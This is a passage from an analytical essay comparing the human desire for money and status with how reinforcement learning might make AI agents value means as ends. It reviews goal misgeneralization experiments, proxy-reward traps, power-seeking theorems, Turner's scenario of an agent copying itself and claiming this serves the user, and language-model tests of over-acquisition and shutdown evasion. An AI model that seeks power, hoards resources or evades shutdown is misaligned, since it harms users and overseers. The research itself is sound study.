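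Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes an experiment in which participants earned chocolates by listening to noises. The well-paid participants earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate only 4.3. They listened to about 214 noises, when 86 would have earned the chocolates they ate. The badly paid participants listened to about 300 noises and earned 2.5 chocolates. Hsee and colleagues conclude that people tend to work until they are tired, not until they have enough.

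In another experiment, participants earned jokes and had to read all of them within three minutes. The ideal number was about 6.6, which left 27 seconds for each. Participants earned 11.3, which left 16 seconds for each. But those who first had to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier afterward.

A comparative drive doesn't easily explain these results, since participants could see no other earners and there was no prize for having the most. They might still have imagined how they would look to the experimenter, or treated the running total on the screen as a score to beat. They may also have learned from ordinary life that more pay is better, and kept following that rule where it was useless.

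A single question removed nearly all of the excess, reducing the number of unnecessary jokes from 4.7 to 0.3. People with an insatiable desire for jokes would hardly have given them up so easily, so most participants probably just weren't thinking about when to stop. Someone might stay at the office too late for a few weeks out of inattention, but inattention is a poor explanation for 30 years of building a fortune, which gives a person many occasions to ask what it is for. Hsee does not claim that the results apply directly to real life.

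#### Hunger

In *Hungry for Money*, Briers, Pandelaere and colleagues (2006) proposed that the desire for money is a modern offshoot of the desire for food. Hungry participants in their experiments were less likely to give to charity than those who had eaten. In a sharing game, participants offered less money if the room smelled of food. The effect also seemed to work in reverse, because participants with a stronger desire for money ate more candy afterward, unless they were watching their weight.

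Giving less to charity is only indirect evidence of wanting more money, and later research casts doubt on whether hunger makes people give less. In *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (2019), Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues tested 795 people in four studies and found no significant effect of hunger on generosity with money or food. Hunger may also make people acquisitive in general. In *Hunger promotes acquisition of nonfood objects* (2015), Xu, Schwarz and Wyer found that hungry people took more free binder clips but did not like them any better.

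A craving can make money less attractive. In their commentary on Lea and Webley, Arthur Markman and colleagues describe an experiment with German students who smoked and had just sat through a long lecture. The researchers gave them all coffee, which increases the urge to smoke, but let only half go outside for a cigarette. They then offered to sell the students tickets for a raffle to be drawn a week later, too late for any prize to satisfy the current craving. When the prize was cash, students who had just smoked bought tickets fairly often, while those who craved a cigarette rarely did, although the cash would have paid for about three cartons. When the prize was cigarettes, students with the craving were slightly more willing than the others to buy tickets.

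Together, these studies give little reason to think that the desire for money rises and falls with hunger, as the desire for food does. This counts against the idea that money is rewarding only because it leads to the next meal. It doesn't help decide between Skinner's bolder claim and a comparative drive, because on either view a full person can want money as much as a hungry one.

#### Money that no longer buys anything

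When a currency collapses, people usually lose interest in it quickly. One commentary includes a photograph of a German woman lighting a stove with banknotes in 1923. Tool Theory predicts this rapid loss of interest, which is hard to explain if people simply love banknotes. A desire for status would also explain it, since owning worthless notes doesn't impress anyone.

Lea and Webley stress that people in countries with high inflation remain very interested in dollars, which they take as a sign that the attraction to money in general outlasts any one currency. But dollars still buy things, so the switch to them supports Tool Theory equally well. The anecdotes they mention of people clinging to old coins are more informative, though people may keep a few coins as souvenirs.

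People often miss slow inflation, unlike a currency collapse, as we would expect if they rely on stored values that they correct only when a mistake is obvious. This supports the learning explanation, but it concerns how accurately people value money, not whether they can have enough of it.

Kemp and Grace suggest looking at frequent-flyer points, which resemble money but buy fewer things. New Zealanders in one survey were willing to pay a median of $50 for 1,000 points that could replace about $12.50 worth of cheap air travel. Members of the airline's program offered more than nonmembers. Perhaps points had become attractive in their own right through long association with rewards. But some members may have been paying for status, since airlines also give their best customers priority and a gold card.

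#### Societies with little to store

People independently invented money fewer than 20 times, by one estimate that Lea and Webley cite, and every other society that uses it got the idea from another society. Lea and Webley know of no society that has given money up, and they infer that it must suit something old in human nature. They may be right, but money's usefulness alone could explain much of its spread.

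The Hadza of Tanzania, who live partly by hunting and gathering, differ in how much contact they have with markets. In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) gave Hadza men and women one of two similar items at random and offered to swap it for the other. People with no attachment to what they own should swap about half the time. Those in remote camps did, but those who lived near markets swapped only about a quarter of the time, apparently because something in their experience had taught them to hold on to possessions. Reluctance to swap an item is much weaker than insatiable greed, but it is evidence that even an ordinary attachment to property can be learned.

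People compete for status even where there is little to own. The anthropologist Richard Lee reports that the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari mock the meat a successful hunter brings home so that he doesn't become arrogant. They probably wouldn't need this custom if success never made anyone arrogant. In traditional Polynesia, chiefs controlled land and its products, so large differences in rank existed without a market.

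High rank also seems to have helped men have children in such societies. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 46 studies and found a correlation of 0.19 between status and reproductive success. It did not differ significantly between foragers and people who farmed or herded. So natural selection could have favored a desire for status long before anyone could accumulate wealth. However, the correlation is modest, and it does not measure how much men wanted status.

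#### Differences between people and between cultures

If a habit is useful to everyone in a society, everyone has a reason to learn it. Large differences between people who grew up in similar circumstances may therefore reflect differences in the strength of innate drives, while differences between cultures suggest learning. In the lottery survey, the share who chose the largest prize varied widely between countries, which suggests that culture plays a large role. But some people in every country chose it, so innate differences may also matter.

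This reasoning is only a rough guide. Two sisters can learn different lessons from growing up in the same home if one was ten when their father lost his job and the other was two. Genes can also affect the desire for money without creating a drive for status, for example by making some people more anxious about the future. Even a study finding that identical twins are similarly greedy would not show which of these causes was responsible.

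### Different answers for money and status

People learn to want money. Those who grow up without it take to it quickly when they move to a society that uses it, and most people abandon a currency that no longer buys anything. Learned value alone doesn't explain well why some people keep wanting more when they already have plenty. It explains this much better if more money keeps bringing them admiration, or if fear of poverty keeps them from ever finding out that they could stop. The insatiable part of the want is innate in the first case and mostly learned in the second, and the same person may well have both.

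The case for an innate drive is stronger for status than for money. People compete for respect even where they can own almost nothing, and the wish for acceptance doesn't fully explain why they value it. Still, everyone has had the chance to learn how useful respect is, so the want could be learned. It seems more likely than not that people innately enjoy being admired, but it is less clear whether they are also born wanting to rank above others, because someone who only wants admiration may compete for it when others want it too. To separate the two, researchers would have to find people who grew up where admiration was plentiful and brought no practical benefits, and see whether they still minded when a neighbor received more.

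## Whether reinforcement learning turns means into ends in AI

According to premise 2 of the transfer argument, reinforcement training in AI attaches value to means through the same learning process as in humans. In one sense this is hardly in doubt, since the formula that gave the bell its value also applies to an agent in a video game, where a key gains value because it opens a chest. But the agent may still value the key only as a means. To find out whether it now pursues keys for their own sake, we have to see what it does with them when there are no chests left to open.

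### Keys without chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a game that Matthew Barnett had proposed three years earlier. An agent moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

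The training mazes did not penalize this behavior. In a maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, an agent that takes every key and an agent that opens as many chests as it can will both open five chests and earn the same reward. In a maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, the first agent picks up five more keys than it needs. If that delays the last chest by 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, that chest is worth 82 percent of what it would have been. The person who has never had more than five coins faces the same ambiguity, because every coin so far has been worth having.

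Researchers call this kind of error goal misgeneralization. In new conditions, the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This agent was good at finding keys, whereas one that bumped into walls would have failed to learn.

It is less clear that the keys had become an end. The agent still opened chests along the way, and it sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the small pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held. This suggests that it was following a crude rule of heading for anything that looks like a key, which is rather different from a miser's attachment to coins.

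Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues raises the question of whether stored value caused the behavior at all. Their agents have a learned critic, which estimates future reward much as the animal with the bell does, and a learned actor, which chooses the moves. During training, the actor uses the critic's estimates to improve. One agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Yet when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials, leaving the spot the critic rated highest.

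So this agent had an outdated value in one part and a different outdated habit in the other. The researchers did not make the same comparison for keys. Their experiment is good evidence that an agent can over-collect a means after learning under scarcity, but it doesn't establish that the agent overvalues the means, which the cached-value explanation of human greed requires.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

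*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar error with a means of protection. Agents gained 1 point for each apple they collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught them. Shields earned nothing, but when a monster ran into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield disappeared. One agent trained on games of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early. Shields then had no use, but it kept collecting them and got fewer apples than an agent that had trained on 200-step games.

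This is like saving for an emergency that can no longer happen. But the error was only partial, because the agent's behavior fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. The error was also easy to prevent. An agent trained on 100-step games, which gave it some experience of safety, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

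In another game, Shah and colleagues let agents keep learning throughout play. The agents earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. At first the agents were so clumsy that getting better at chopping always earned them more reward. They kept improving until they had cut down nearly everything, and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually they learned to chop only when at least seven trees remained. The lack of reward corrected them, as it would correct a person who spends coins and gets nothing. But when the researchers made it impossible for an empty forest to regrow, the agents still cut down every tree, and no later learning could bring the trees back.

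### How much plenty an agent has to see

If scarcity in training causes the error, some experience of plenty should correct it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measured how much is needed, using their own version of the key game. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a few had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents collected too many keys unless about 10 percent or more of the mazes had surplus keys. For a person, this would be like having more money than they could use in one week out of ten and being poor in the other nine.

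A small share of mazes with surplus keys may not be enough to train out the habit of chasing keys, because training is never perfect. Suppose that 1 percent of mazes have surplus keys, and that an agent loses everything in those mazes by chasing them. It still earns 99 percent of the best possible total. If training typically ends 2 percent short of that total, it may well end with this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that this kind of error can survive training. Whether it does also depends on which habits the network learns most easily.

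Their remedy is to give the agent more practice in the mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible result, a shortfall called regret. If an agent opens one chest in a maze where it could have opened three, its regret is 2. A second program searches for high-regret mazes and uses them more often, so mazes with surplus keys become common in training for as long as the agent mishandles them. In theory, an agent that keeps its worst regret low enough cannot make the error, and in practice the method usually did better than ordinary training.

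One variant did worse on keys and chests, though. Calculating regret requires the best possible score in a maze, which this variant estimated from the best score the agent had achieved there. With only three chests, the agent seldom did well by luck, so the estimates were too low and the program missed the mazes it needed. When the researchers supplied the true best scores, the program's most flexible version prevented the error at every rate they tested, down to one surplus maze in 100,000.

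These results suggest that agents over-collect because of what they have experienced, and that the error may not be an inevitable product of reinforcement learning. To correct it, designers still need to train agents in situations of plenty and reward the right behavior there. This is easy in a maze but much harder for an agent that manages money or negotiates with people, because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might have more than enough.

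### Episodes, frozen weights and no hunger

AI training also differs from a human life in ways that affect whether an outdated value survives. Training usually consists of episodes, which are separate games that each start over. The agent with the keys never carried any of them into the next maze, so it could not build up a fortune or go from poor to rich, as people can. A designer can also choose episodes that teach an agent what a surplus is worth, whereas nobody plans people's lives to teach them this.

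After training, engineers often freeze the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A person can learn from a few disappointments that coins have lost their value, but an agent with frozen weights keeps its old estimate of a key's value even after 500 useless keys. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more reward, even though it could observe the reward. Some agents learn to adjust within a single episode by using their memory of recent events, but this one did not when its partner misled it.

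The lack of a body may matter even more, because in most of these games even the "food" never stops being rewarding. Shah and colleagues' agent got as much reward for the hundredth apple as for the first. An AI agent can therefore pursue something without limit simply because its designers put no limit on the reward, and explaining this doesn't require a theory of how means become ends. Designers can build in a limit, as in the simulated animals that kept two nutrients in balance, but only if they choose to. Most people in the chocolate experiment seem to have stopped earning because they were tired. An agent doesn't get tired, so its designers also have to decide whether to penalize effort.

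Premise 2 is therefore more secure about how value forms than about what happens to it later. An outdated value lasts longer in a model with frozen weights than it would in a person, but varied training makes such a value less likely to form.

### When the reward pays for the means

In the experiments with keys and shields, the reward was correct but the agent generalized badly from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes the opposite case, in which the agent learns exactly what it is rewarded for but is rewarded for a means as if it were an end. The paper calls a goal instrumental if a person pursues it for what it leads to, and terminal if the person pursues it for its own sake.

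Their example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, where it earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, say 1 percent, of reaching the means. From there it can stay or move on to the end, and after one step at the end it always returns to the common state. The true reward, which reflects what people actually want, is −1 at the means, which is unpleasant but necessary, and 100 at the end. Suppose the designers train the agent on a proxy that matches the true reward everywhere except at the means, where it gives 5.

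A full round trip takes 102 steps on average, of which the agent spends 100 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. The true reward for the trip is 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step. The proxy gives 105 for the same trip, or 1.03 per step. The agent can do better on the proxy by never finishing:

| Behavior | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep making round trips | 0.97 | 1.03 |
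| Stay at the means | −1 | 5 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy stays at the means forever, which is the worst possible result for the people it serves. A small mistake in the proxy is enough to cause this. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 at the means has the same effect, even though 0.99 is less than 1 percent of the reward at the end. The agent can collect the small reward at every step, but it can rarely reach the end to collect the large one.

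Designers may make this mistake because they often learn the reward from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In a common method, designers show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, ask which they prefer, and look for a reward function that would explain the answers. This method assumes people judge only the reward within each clip, but a sensible person also considers whether the clip leaves the agent in a promising position.

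In the three-state example, compared with being in the common state, being at the end is worth about 99 more and being at the means about 97 more, because the end is only one step away. If people take the future into account in this way when they compare single steps, then with enough comparisons the method learns these values and treats them as rewards. Even a small share of value in the proxy is enough to make staying at the means more rewarding than making round trips. If the proxy is 97 percent true reward and 3 percent value, staying earns about 1.94 per step and making round trips about 1.00.

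This supplies the step from value to reward that was missing from Mill's, Allport's and Simmel's explanations of the miser. People say how much they value a means, and engineers record the answer as reward. But the conversion happens in the design of the training, not in the agent's own learning, so it is only weak evidence that human misers and AI agents come to want means by the same process.

Reinforcement learning has turned a means into an end in practice, at least in a video game. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human judgments. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward function rewarded it for being close to success. Marklund and colleagues imagine the same problem in an AI therapist for people with compulsions. If the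 therapist is rewarded for every short period in which a patient resists the compulsion, it may get the most reward by arranging endless short periods of resistance and never curing anyone.

In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that designers can reward progress without creating this trap by rewarding changes in position. The agent might gain 5 when it reaches the means and lose 5 when it leaves, so it earns nothing extra by staying. The bonuses cancel over a round trip, as the intermediate drives do in the homeostatic formula. But this helps only designers who know which part of their reward is a bonus for progress, and they usually don't know this when the reward is learned from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, and they leave open how often real tasks combine a rare end with a means that the agent can repeat without limit.

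### Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking

Alex Turner, who defends premise 2, also has an argument for why an agent's own learning might make power an end. By power he means generalized means such as money, computing resources and control. The argument runs as follows:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce whatever behavior completes tasks reliably, and the behavior will generalize.
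3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce it again and again for actions that gained power.
6. The parts of the network that this strengthens will probably favor gaining power for the AI itself, and not only for the user.

Turner concludes that the AI will probably seek power for its own sake when it can. This is close to Skinner's account of money, except that here power is what comes before many different successes. In a mild case, the agent would habitually reserve a little extra computing time as a precaution. In a serious one, it would copy itself to another computer for safety and explain that this serves the user. It could do this without any long-term plan and while otherwise caring about people.

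The first five premises are plausible for agents that do business or manage computers. The sixth is much less certain. An agent that gains power because a task requires it takes the same actions as one that gains power for its own sake, so rewarding those actions could strengthen either tendency. Turner makes this point himself, but it is better evidence that training might make an agent seek power for its own sake than that it probably will. The key experiments suggest that the outcome depends on how often training includes tasks in which more power is useless or a disadvantage. Companies pay for computing time, so they have a reason to penalize agents that waste it. They may be slower to penalize an agent for collecting passwords or contacts it doesn't need, because those cost almost nothing.

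Turner makes two predictions for systems built within about three years. He expects agents to be easier to steer toward seeking power than toward other goals. He also expects them to seek power in situations unlike their training, but in ways that don't seem to be part of a larger plan. He compares this with flattery in chatbots, which people have rewarded across many kinds of conversation and which is now easy to bring out.

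One critic replied that all of this is ordinary instrumental power-seeking. An agent that has to handle many kinds of tasks should keep some resources in reserve even if it can't say what for, just as people buy insurance. Every agent also has to stop reasoning at some point and act, so a sensible policy may simply include a part of the network that favors saving without working out the reasons each time. Turner reportedly answered that he means something else, an agent that seeks power without any plan that calls for it.

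The critic is right that the two predictions do not separate these views very well, because a useful habit of keeping reserves would fulfill both. But the views differ about an agent that knows it has enough. Suppose an agent has finished its only task, and the user has said that the computers will shut down in ten minutes. An agent that wanted computing time only for the task has no reason to rent more. If it rents more anyway, at the user's expense, the habit has continued after it stopped being useful. Researchers have begun running tests of this kind on language models.

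### Acquiring without limit by planning alone

A more serious objection to the transfer argument is that an agent might never stop acquiring resources even if learning had not made it value power for its own sake. Suppose a program has to complete a calculation, and each extra computer halves its chance of failing. The first computer lowers that chance from 100 percent to 50, and the second lowers it to 25. If adding a computer is as bad as raising the chance of failure by one in a thousand, the program should stop after nine. If it is as bad as raising the chance by one in a million, the program should stop after 19. If adding computers has no downside, the program should never stop.

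This program is like the retiree who saves against medical bills, except that the retiree would rather do something else than work another week, while a planner whose only goal is the calculation has nothing else to do. If the goal is open-ended, such as proving as many theorems as possible, the planner may never stop acquiring computers, even expensive ones, because each one lets it prove more theorems. Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that might turn the whole planet, people included, into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

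The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some means are useful for so many final goals that intelligent agents will probably pursue them whatever their goals are. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version. It concerns optimal policies, the best possible behavior for a given reward, and makes no assumption about how an agent learned.

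The proof relies on counting. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. Behind the first is a single room, where it stays switched off forever. Behind the second are three rooms, and it can settle in any of them. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the room with the highest reward is behind the second door. An agent that maximizes long-run reward should therefore avoid being switched off under three quarters of these reward functions.

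The original theorem guaranteed only that at least half of the orders favor the option with more possibilities. A sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this to at least three quarters for an example like the one with the doors. It also suggests that in *Pac-Man*, which has far more possible states, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

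These results are about keeping options open, which is not the same as acquiring without limit. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a position that leads to one room has a power of 1/2, and a position that offers a choice of two has 2/3. Ten rooms give 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99. Power can never exceed the reward of the best room in the world, averaged over the same goals. An agent gains a lot from its second option and almost nothing from its hundredth, so a small penalty would be enough to stop it from seeking more. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

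Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closer to the case of money by considering resources that improve an agent's chances whatever it wants. Suppose an agent can make any one of three outcomes 60 percent likely without extra money and 90 percent likely with it. If the agent has any preference among the outcomes, it should choose the money and take risks to get it. If it cares about only one outcome, it should accept up to a one-in-three chance of ending up with nothing, because two thirds of 90 percent is 60 percent.

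Real choices are seldom so simple, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will choose. Imagine ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25 percent, with the rest equally likely:

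| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: only one outcome is bad | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: only one outcome is good | 11% | 25% |

The easy-to-please agent should choose the first option and the hard-to-please one the second. Similarly, whether a planner ever has enough depends on its goals. Near-absolute power would tempt most agents that had a good chance of getting it, but it would tempt them much less if their prospects were already good without it or if they had to sacrifice a lot to pursue it. Tarsney thinks the argument is of little use for predicting how agents would behave in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and must sacrifice a lot to gain more power.

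In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, let alone pursuing it whatever the consequences. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The program with the free computers has only one goal, so it has no competing reason to hold back. Whether trained agents will be like that depends on their training, which the theorems do not cover.

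He also challenges the counting. Suppose the first door leads to ten rooms where the agent counts sheep forever, instead of one room where it is switched off. The best of the 13 rooms is then behind the first door in 10 cases out of 13, so by the same reasoning most agents should choose to count sheep. That seems absurd because a real agent would see little difference between the ten rooms. But then the number of rooms isn't a good guide to what an agent would want. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but that doesn't make a passerby likely to want to harm her.

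These objections are strong against the argument that our agents will seek power because most possible agents do. They are weaker when an agent has a known goal that more resources would plainly help it reach, such as earning as much profit as possible. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked how far convergence holds for an agent with randomly chosen desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow found some tendency to keep options open but argued that taking power from humans could also close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A critic of Gallow's models replied that they leave out actions like acquiring resources, which an agent takes only to improve its later position.

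Thorstad also doubts that learning would turn means into ends in a language model. A simple agent may hoard keys, he argues, but a language model has learned from text on nearly every subject and can explain why hoarding them is a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about the strategy, it rejected the idea as inefficient. His argument about broad experience fits the experiments in which more varied training removed the error. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence, since many people who work too much can also explain why they should stop.

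Planning is therefore a possible source of endless acquisition that premise 1 leaves out, and it needs a different remedy from learned attachment. Having plenty should weaken a learned attachment to keys or money, but a planner would only learn from it to estimate more accurately how much the next computer helps. To stop the planner, designers would have to give it a goal it can complete, or make it weigh what others lose when it takes something.

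## Whether language-model agents stop when they have enough

The transfer argument is harder to test on language models than on agents that collect keys and shields. Before any reinforcement training, a language model learns to predict human text, which includes many misers, tycoons and pieces of advice to save more. If the model later takes more than it needs, the cause could be that text rather than reinforcement.

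Suppose a user asks an agent to book hotel rooms for 40 conference guests, and the agent books 50 at the user's expense. It may be imitating event planners who always book extra. If the user wrote that nobody must go without a bed, it may be following that instruction. It may be allowing for guests who bring a colleague. Or its training may have rewarded it so often after a booking that it now values bookings themselves. If it was allowing for extra guests, telling it that the guest list is final should stop the extra bookings. If it was following the instruction, deleting the sentence about beds should stop them. If they continue after both changes, imitation and learned value both remain possible, and comparing copies of the model from before and after reinforcement training would help to tell them apart.

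An agent shows non-satiation only if it keeps acquiring something after it has met the stated need, the extra amount costs something, and nobody has told it to get as much as possible. If an agent booking rooms for guests has miscounted them, it fails the first condition, because as far as it can tell it still needs rooms. If the extra rooms are free, taking them is weak evidence of non-satiation. Ten spare rooms might be just a generous margin, so a good test would keep offering rooms to see whether the agent ever declines.

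### Businesses with no finish line

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email, set prices and collected the cash. Its score was its final net worth, including unsold stock. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218 over five runs, while a person who played for five hours reached $844.

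A high score is not evidence that the agent has an appetite for money. The agent is told to run a profitable business and given no balance at which to stop, so stopping at $1,000 would mean doing the job worse. Backlund and Petersson present the simulation as a test of whether models can acquire capital, and it doesn't show whether they would do so unasked.

In its best run, Sonnet filled its storage with more and more products. Judging by the logs, this was probably not hoarding but a result of Sonnet ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of using the ones it had. Agents also stopped for reasons unrelated to having enough. In one run, Sonnet wrongly believed its orders had arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee continued.

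Those models are nearly two years old. *AutoVend* (2026) lists many newer simulations, including a version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year and another in which several agents compete. Most still score agents mainly by how much they accumulate, so they have the same limitation. A small change would make these simulations more informative. The owner could ask for $3,000 to pay for a repair and explain that each further day of trading takes up more of her time. If an agent kept ordering soda after it had the $3,000, researchers would need to explain why.

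### Two numbers near a target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave language models tasks in which too much is as bad as too little. They tested two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in runs of 100 steps. At each step the model read a few numbers and a reward, and replied with how much to consume or harvest. There were four tasks:

- harvesting potatoes that grow back faster when more of them remain
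- keeping one bodily quantity near a target despite random ups and downs
- keeping two independent quantities near their targets
- dividing ten units of effort per step between two goods, each of which brings less reward the more of it the model already has

Both models handled the single target well. They ate when the level was low and waited when it was high, so they could recognize "enough" and act on it. With two targets, they often started well and then drove one quantity far past its target while the other stayed close. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini overconsumed the second quantity now and then from step 8, and from step 31 it raised its consumption by five units almost every time:

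| Step | Units consumed | Distance above the target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose put the start of two other runaways at steps 42 and 67. In the task with two goods, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all ten into the first good. It finished with 1,076 of the first good and 154 of the second. If the reward had followed a logarithmic curve, another unit of the second good would by then have been worth seven times as much as another unit of the first.

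The published results do not show how common these failures are. A separate summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that some runs succeeded to the end and that a model usually did not recover once a runaway began. It avoids averages because runaways start at different steps and can affect either quantity, so averaging would hide them. That is a good reason to show individual runs, but the summary could still have included a count of failed runs.

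The runaways nearly meet the criterion. The models kept consuming after reaching the target, and the excess lowered their reward. But the instruction in the prompt to "optimise for the best rewards" might have suggested that more is better, even though they had to stop to get the best rewards.

Even so, appetite is probably the wrong explanation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several hypotheses, including a default toward maximizing and a drift in the model's internal state over a long, repetitive task. The one that fits best is that the models increasingly copied their own recent replies. A program trained to predict text can easily continue a series such as 15, 20, 25, 30. In the potato task, GPT-4o mini began repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4, and was still doing so at step 100. Copying could explain both this pattern, which was pointless but not greedy, and the ones that look greedy. A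 simple test would be to repeat the experiment without showing the models their earlier replies, which they didn't need for the task.

### A key that opens nothing

The agent that over-collected keys in mazes with few chests had learned that habit in similar mazes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a weaker attraction to keys in OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received the whole maze as text and moved one square at a time toward a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

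Then the researchers removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. About 97 percent of its moves were the best available, but three quarters of the rest took it toward the key. Another maze had two equally short paths, one with a key on it. The model took that key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal 71 percent of the time in that maze, compared with 76 percent in an identical maze without a key.

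Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task in the prompt did not always override this association. If so, the attraction to keys acts like a cached value, but it may come from text about games rather than from any reward for collecting keys. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, which may have suggested that the key mattered.

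The experiment shows that a language model will sometimes take a useless key even though doing so sets it back slightly. It doesn't show insatiability, because there was only one key to take and the model usually left it alone. A more direct test of insatiability would put ten more keys in the maze after the model has opened the only door.

### Before and after reinforcement training

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of scenarios to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing models from different companies cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, data and much else.

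Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, instead followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, as in mathematics and coding. Each copy responded to the same 76 scenarios, and GPT-4o judged whether the response contained instrumental reasoning of a worrying kind:

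| Stage | Responses flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25% |
| After learning from pairs | 29 | 38% |
| Reinforcement, step 200 | 35 | 46% |
| Reinforcement, step 800 | 17 | 22% |
| Final model | 9 | 12% |

Comparing only an early copy of the model with the final one would have hidden the rise in the middle. A larger version of the model also dropped overall, from 36 percent to 22.

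The peak is the least reliable part of the result. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of those from step 200, but on 88 percent of those from the final model. The later decline could also be partly an artifact, because the researchers cut off every response at a fixed length. If the model learned to write longer reasoning, more of its responses may have been cut off before they reached anything worth flagging.

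Taken at face value, the decline is evidence against the idea that reinforcement training of any kind makes a model seek power. It is much weaker evidence against Turner's argument, which depends on training tasks that involve gaining power, since solving an equation rarely requires money or passwords. The scenarios also concern behavior such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception, and a model could avoid all of these and still take more than it needs, for example by booking 50 rooms for 40 guests.

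Instructions can matter more than any stage of training. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) compares models with a short added instruction that either encourages or discourages instrumental behavior. In a 30-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, the rate of such behavior was about 82 percent with the encouraging instruction and 3 percent with the discouraging one. In a smaller model without that training, the rates were 66 and 24 percent. Because a few words in a prompt can create or remove most of what looks like a drive, the criterion excludes agents that someone has told to maximize.

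### Taking more than the job requires

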